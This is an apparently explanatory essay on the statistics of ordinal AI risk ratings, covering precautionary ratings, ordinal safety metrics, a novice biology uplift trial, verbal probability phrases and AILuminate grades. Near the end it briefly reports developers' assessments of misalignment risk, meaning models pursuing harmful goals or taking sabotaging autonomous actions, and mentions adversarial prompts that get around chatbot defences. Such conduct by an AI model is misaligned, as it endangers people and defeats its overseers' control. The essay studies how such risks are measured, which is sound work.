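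Equal spacing is most explicit in the classifier's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100. The classifier is a cumulative model with its own estimated cut points, but the score is the expected level number, rescaled. An item given a probability of 1 of being "safe leaning disputed" therefore scores 25, and one given a probability of 1 of being "boundary uncertain" scores 50, wherever the cut points lie.

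In a separate test, people compared 600 pairs of examples. They agreed with the order of the scores in 34% of pairs less than 5 points apart (many of the rest were ties), 87% of pairs between 15 and 30 points apart, and 97% of pairs at least 50 points apart. This supports the researchers' advice to trust large differences and distrust small ones, but not the assumption that scores are equally spaced, because the results combine gaps from all parts of the scale. Separate results for 25-point gaps near the bottom and top of the scale would be more informative.

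### Ratings that nobody could rule out

All these methods assume that each rating is settled, but a precautionary rating leaves more than one category possible. An analyst can treat such a rating as incomplete data by listing the possible categories and calculating the summary with the lowest and then the highest.

Suppose a developer has rated ten models. Four are below High, three are shown to be High, and three are rated High because the developer could not rule it out. The share at High or above is between 30%, if none of the last three is really High, and 60%, if all of them are. Reporting the midpoint, 45%, would assume that half of the precautionary ratings are correct, which the developer has not claimed.

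Unlike a confidence interval, this range describes what is unknown about these ten models, and it would not shrink if the developer rated a thousand models in the same way. An analyst who also treats the ten as a sample from a larger population can combine the two uncertainties by taking the lower end of the exact interval for 3 of 10 and the upper end for 6 of 10. The resulting range, 7% to 88%, is nearly useless, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty in ten ratings.

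The same calculation works for OpenAI's cybersecurity announcements in 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex's precautionary High rating means it could be below High or at High. Astra could be at High or Critical, because OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical. The share of these two models at High or above was therefore between 50% and 100%, and the share at Critical was between 0% and 50%. Once OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the share at Critical was exactly 50%. The range for High or above did not change, because there was no new information about GPT-5.3-Codex.

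Bounds show which comparisons hold however the precautionary ratings are resolved. Suppose a second developer has five models below High and five shown to be High, a share of 50%. The first developer's share is 60% if its precautionary ratings count as High and 30% if they count as below High, so the ratings don't determine which developer's models look more dangerous. A league table that took every High at face value would penalise the more cautious company. If the second developer's share were 70%, it would be higher than the first's in either case. For medians and pairwise measures, the analyst does the same two calculations, setting one group's unresolved ratings as low as possible and the other's as high as possible, then the reverse.

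The bounds depend on the developer's wording. If it had called all six models High without saying which ratings were precautionary, the lower bound would fall to 0%. The upper bound of 60% also assumes that the developer had ruled out High for the other four models. If its tests only failed to find the capability, the upper bound is 100%.

The highest open category is the sensible one to use when deciding on safeguards, which is the purpose of a precautionary rating. But using only that category to estimate how fast capabilities are growing would make a developer's increasing caution look like a jump in danger.

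### Checking two methods from AI safety

Researchers have proposed several measures for ordered safety ratings. One way to test such a measure is to recode the categories and see whether the result changes.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a paper from Google, measure how well raters' scores from 0 to 4 follow the severity of a safety violation. They need a yes-or-no reference, which comes either from trained raters with written guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. Their "weighted recall area" adds up, over the scores *s*,

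P(score below *s*, if safe) × P(score of exactly *s*, if unsafe).

The total is the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. This is the probability of superiority without the half point for ties. It uses only the order of the categories, but without the half point, raters who spread their scores more tend to get a higher total. A rater who guesses at random among all five scores gets 0.40, while one who guesses at random between two of them gets 0.25.

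Their second measure, "monotonic precision area", checks whether each higher score is a stronger sign of danger. For each score, it takes the share of items labeled unsafe in the reference and subtracts the highest such share among the lower scores, repeating this for every lower starting point. It then adds up the differences and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 for five scores. Replacing the scores 0 to 4 with other increasing numbers doesn't change the result, so this measure also passes the test. But every score the rater used counts equally, even one given to only three items. A rater who gives 0 to every safe item and 4 to every unsafe one gets a perfect 1 on the first measure but only 1/6 on the second. Mishra and colleagues intend this because they want to reward raters who use the whole scale, but a low value doesn't by itself show poor judgment.

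The second measure showed differences that the first mostly did not. For AI-generated images, with trained raters as the reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision but distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as others. With the crowd as the reference, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. The raters' scores were the same in both analyses, so the results depend partly on whose judgment is treated as correct.

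Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank kinds of harm in *AI Harmonics* using 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. They order nine groups of affected people by severity, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9, and stress that the order is only illustrative. For each kind of harm, they plot the cumulative share of annotations against each group's rank divided by nine, and call the area under the curve AIH. They write that AIH relies only on the ranking and that giving the top group a 10 instead of a 9 would change nothing.

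That is true only because the formula discards the analyst's numbers and puts equally spaced ones in their place. If *f*ₖ is the share of annotations for rank *k* out of *M*, the area is

AIH = Σ *f*ₖ(*k* − ½)/*M* = (average rank − ½)/*M*.

AIH is therefore an ordinary average of the codes 1 to *M*, shifted and rescaled. Political and economic harm came first with 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9.

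An illustrative table in the same paper shows the consequence. Harm A has 10 incidents rated 1 and 15 rated 2, and Harm B has 25 rated 1 and 29 rated 3. The average ratings are 1.60 and 2.07, so B ranks as more severe. If the categories are coded 1, 2.9 and 3 instead, the averages are 2.14 and 2.07, and A ranks as more severe. The ranking reverses only if the gap between the first two codes is more than 8.5 times the gap between the last two, so B's lead is fairly secure, but it does depend on the spacing.

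The rankings barely changed when Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups in the order or deleted up to 80% of the annotations, but neither test varied the spacing. The curves in their paper would provide a better check, because one kind of harm dominates another when the two curves differ but never cross.

In *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025) warn that arbitrary numbers for ordinal categories can distort results, but their basic measure of predictive accuracy still depends on such numbers. It uses only the order of the predictions, but it adds up the numerical values of the outcomes. Suppose three cases have the true ratings 1, 2 and 3. One classifier swaps the lower two and another swaps the upper two, and both score 0.75. If the top rating is coded 10 instead of 3, the first scores 0.94 and the second 0.56.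 With the codes 1, 9 and 10, the first scores 0.56 and the second 0.94.

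## Testing whether the categories are valid

A ranking by medians or exceedance shares can stay the same under every increasing recoding and still be wrong, because the categories may not track danger. Suppose evaluators rate models on written virology questions and call the result "biological risk". If the questions test book knowledge but an attack depends mainly on laboratory skill, a model rated High may help an attacker no more than a model rated below High. Every count and interval would then be wrong about the risk, even though it correctly summarized performance on the questions. No statistic computed from the ratings can reveal this mistake, because the ratings would be the same whether or not the questions measured the risk.

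Few AI ratings come with evidence that their categories are valid. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Of those, 14 base their levels on a principled reason, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Most benchmarks (79%) mainly report the share of responses that fail, which avoids the spacing problem but counts a mild failure the same as a severe one. Yu and colleagues also point out that benchmarks use a set of prompts to represent safety and then a score to represent the responses, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

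Evaluators can check whether independent raters choose the same category, whether higher categories go with worse outcomes, whether the categories lie along one dimension, and whether a label means the same thing across domains, companies and versions of a framework.

### Would a second team choose the same level?

Agreement comes first because disagreement weakens every later check. Suppose half of a set of models are truly High, and a team misclassifies a quarter of the models in each half. If truly High models cause 10 incidents on average and the others cause 2, the models labelled High will average 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 incidents, and the rest will average 4. The measured difference is then 4 incidents, half the true difference of 8.

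An analyst can estimate this loss without knowing the true levels. If two teams each err with probability *e*, independently of each other, the difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, and the share *A* of models on which they agree satisfies

(1 − 2*e*)² = 2*A* − 1.

In the example, the teams agree on 62.5% of models, so the factor is √0.25, or one half. The formula fails if the teams make the same mistakes, for instance by trusting a test whose answers leaked into the training data. Scores can also agree closely without measuring harm. In AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine, a language model's scores for refusals match human scores closely, with a kappa of 0.86. This agreement supports the count of refusals, but not the assumption that a model which refuses more often does less harm.

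Developers' own risk levels have had little testing of this kind. The closest example is a review by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that the argument did not adequately support that level. A reviewer can conclude this and still believe that the risk is very low, so the review isn't a second rating. METR also started from Anthropic's case, while an independent rater would see only the evidence.

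Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has part of what a better test needs, with sections on how to select external reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. A developer could remove its conclusion from the file it gives reviewers and ask several teams to assign a risk level. The test would need to include models near a boundary between levels, because easy cases inflate agreement. Two teams that each put 90% of models below High at random would still agree about 82% of the time on whether a model is below High.

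### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Danger ratings are hard to validate against actual harm because a high rating can trigger safeguards that prevent the harm. Suppose that, without safeguards, models rated High would cause 20 incidents each and other models would cause 4 each. If a High rating triggers safeguards that stop 80% of incidents, models in both groups cause 4 each, and even a perfectly accurate rating would appear unrelated to harm. Incident records are also a poor sample. Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract the most attention over the most likely or most severe ones.

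An experiment can avoid both problems by measuring what people achieve with unprotected models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

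| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |

The people with LLMs did slightly worse, but with only nine completions in total, the ratio is very uncertain. Its 95% interval, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both predicted ratios. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

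The trial also has an ordered outcome, because participants complete the steps of each task in sequence. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks they divided into steps, and a larger share of the LLM group than of the other group reached each one except the last step of DNA assembly. In the observed data, the LLM group therefore stochastically dominates the other group on the remaining three tasks. An ordered-category model put the probability that LLMs helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Such progress matters if people who get further eventually finish, but completion is the most dangerous outcome, and the trial provides the least information about it.

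The trial measures something close to OpenAI's High level in biology, which depends on meaningful help to novices, but it neither confirms nor refutes the label. "Meaningful" has no numerical threshold, and the interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Participants could also switch freely among the three companies' models, so the trial compares having LLMs with not having them, rather than a High model with a lower-rated one. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Later models may help more, and people may get better at using them.

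A direct test of the categories would compare a group using a model rated High with a group using a model rated lower. If the true completion rates were 6.6% and 13.2%, the researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Easier tasks would require fewer people but provide less evidence about the hardest steps.

### One property or several

A single scale from low to high assumes that the cases differ mainly in one respect. If several tests measure one ability and differ only in difficulty, a model that passes a hard test should pass all the easier ones. Four pass-or-fail tests can produce 16 patterns of results, and only five fit this order. Chance will cause some exceptions, but many exceptions would mean that models with the same number of passes have different abilities. Evaluators should then report those abilities separately.

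The laboratory trial suggests that LLMs may help more with some biology tasks than with others. LLM users got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other participants. In DNA assembly, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. A single figure for help with biology would hide this difference, although the trial is too small to establish it firmly. The order of the tasks is not evidence that the skills form ordered levels, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production.

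According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned safety ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate benchmark in ordinary use, but every model tested became less safe when testers used adversarial prompts to get around its defences. That result is compatible with a single dimension, since a harder test lowers everyone's score. A second dimension would show up as a change in the models' order. The report also found that training meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made other aspects worse, which is stronger evidence of more than one dimension. An overall grade for all three would therefore combine properties that can move in opposite directions. Similarly, a question about hate speech can have cut points out of order when its answers don't form a single sequence.

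### The same label in different places

A risk category that works well within one company can mislead people who compare companies. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers use a capability threshold to decide when to withhold a model or stop development, while others use it to trigger a particular set of safeguards. They contrast this with American aviation, where a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failure for every manufacturer.

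Developers also use different baselines. Many rate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to an existing situation. They may compare the model with human performance, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a company releases ten models in a row and each is 20% riskier than the one before. It could truthfully call every increase small, although the last model is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as risky as the starting point. Two companies that both report "no significant increase" may therefore be describing very different levels of risk.

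In a bridging exercise, evaluators would rate the same models under each company's definitions, or under the old and new versions of one framework, to show how much the labels differ. If 8 of 20 models are High under one set of definitions and 13 are High under the other, the second set has a lower threshold for High. The companies would have to share enough evidence for outsiders to rate their models under another company's definitions.

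### How readers understand "very low"

Even if writers apply a worded level consistently, readers may take it to mean something else. The best evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines its phrases by probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability the writers intended. Some saw only the phrases, some could also open the IPCC's definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The table combines the first two groups.

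| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the text | Median reading, numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, the median reader assigned "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. About 64% of readers reversed the order of at least one pair of phrases, and 50% still did so when the text included the numbers. A separate table of definitions helped only a little, even though readers could open it at any time.

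Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries: people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average. Printing numbers next to the words helped here too, and Fordham University reports that it doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

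Expert bodies don't agree on what the words mean either. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists the scales of several organisations, and a 62% chance is "likely" on NATO's scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The American intelligence guidelines tested in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, so a 15% risk is "very unlikely" under those guidelines but not on the IPCC's scale. What the IPCC's percentages measure is also disputed. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) argues that they express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim under some scoring method.

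Anthropic's wording for misalignment risk, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, raises the same difficulties. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report defined the event as misaligned autonomous actions that "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes", but its conclusion gives the probability only in words. Anthropic later used nearly the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6.

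Anthropic then kept using the phrase "very low" while its view of the risk changed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, called the alignment risk very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 carried over the "very low" rating from an earlier model. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further passage that puts the risk higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

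Someone who recorded only the labels would see no change until August and then a jump, even though the earlier increases could have been larger than the August one. If "very low" meant anything below 1%, the risk could have risen from 0.1% to 0.9% without changing the label, while a further rise to 1.1% would have changed it. Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models are more informative than the labels because they at least preserve the order.

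The range of risks a rating covers also matters. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". That statement covers weapons, automated research and misalignment together, with safeguards in place, so it can't be ranked against a "very low" for misalignment alone. The climate experiments don't show how people read "very low risk", a different phrase about a different subject. But readers in those experiments made little use of a table kept elsewhere, which is good reason to print a range beside the phrase every time it appears.

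### Grades computed from a measured rate

Anchoring solves part of the problem by tying each category to a measured quantity. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots by the share of their responses that violate a written standard. Four of its five grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last two columns show how the rules apply to two invented reference rates.

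| Grade | Rule | Violations if the reference has 2% | Violations if the reference has 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference | above 6% | above 3% |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Excellent | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

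The known boundaries of these categories are a reason to analyse the violation rate and use the grade only for display. With a 2% reference, a system with 29 violations in 1,000 responses is Good and one with 31 is Fair, although the gap is a quarter of a standard error. Two systems with 2 and 9 violations are both Very Good, although the second fails 4.5 times as often. Averaging the grades would reintroduce the arbitrary spacing between grades that the benchmark had avoided.

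The moving reference also affects trends. An unchanged chatbot that violates the standard in 2% of responses drops from Good to Fair when the reference improves from 2% to 1%. If the reference reached 0.2%, the Very Good range would disappear, because half of 0.2% is the boundary for Excellent. A relative grade helps a buyer compare a product with its rivals, but the violation rate is a better measure of whether chatbots are becoming safer.

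Anchoring a grade to a rate doesn't make the rate valid. The rate still depends on which prompts the benchmark contains and which model scores the responses, and a violation on a test is not itself a harm. Yu and colleagues show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in risk when how often users make dangerous requests is taken into account. For example, if two chatbots each fail on 2% of such requests, but one receives them in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the other in 1 of every 10,000, the first produces 20 harmful responses per million conversations and the second produces 2.

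### Replacing levels with probabilities and losses

A more ambitious proposal is to define the categories by expected harm. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting where experts discussed a common standard for such tiers. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, with the safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. They think cybersecurity is the best place to start, because it has established methods, a record of past incidents and a system for reporting new ones.

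Analysts produce such an estimate by breaking an attack into stages, estimating each stage without AI, and judging how much AI changes it. Ziosi and colleagues describe one project that did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, using benchmark results as indirect evidence. The outcome has units, so analysts can add and average the estimates.

The objection is that most of the inputs are unchecked expert opinions, and multiplying them compounds their errors. Suppose an estimate is the product of five inputs, each of which could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12 (3 raised to the power √5). If the experts share a bias that makes every input three times too high, the product is 3⁵, or 243, times too high. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide this uncertainty and look more precise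 than the evidence justifies.

The novice trial shows that the worry is justified. Experts and superforecasters expected 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. Only 4 of 77 did (exact 95% interval about 1% to 13%), so the forecast was clearly too high. Their 12% forecast for the internet group was compatible with the result. The error could be detected only because the forecasters had given a number. If they had predicted "meaningful" help, both sides of the argument could still claim to have been right.

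That advantage shrinks as the events become rarer. Ruling out a violation rate of 0.1% at the usual 95% level takes about 3,700 responses without a violation. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a 0.1% annual chance that a system causes a catastrophe would take about 3,700 system-years without one. Forecasters can build a record on more frequent events, such as how many novices finish a laboratory step, but accuracy on those doesn't guarantee accuracy on catastrophes.

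Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that some estimates would have error bars that are too large, and they doubt that current methods can quantify the loss of control over an AI system or damage to fundamental rights. For such risks they recommend tiers based on detailed scenarios, in which the top tier is the full harm and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. Where scenarios don't work either, they would use capability levels. A developer using capability levels could still publish, next to each level, a few numerical predictions that can be checked within a year.
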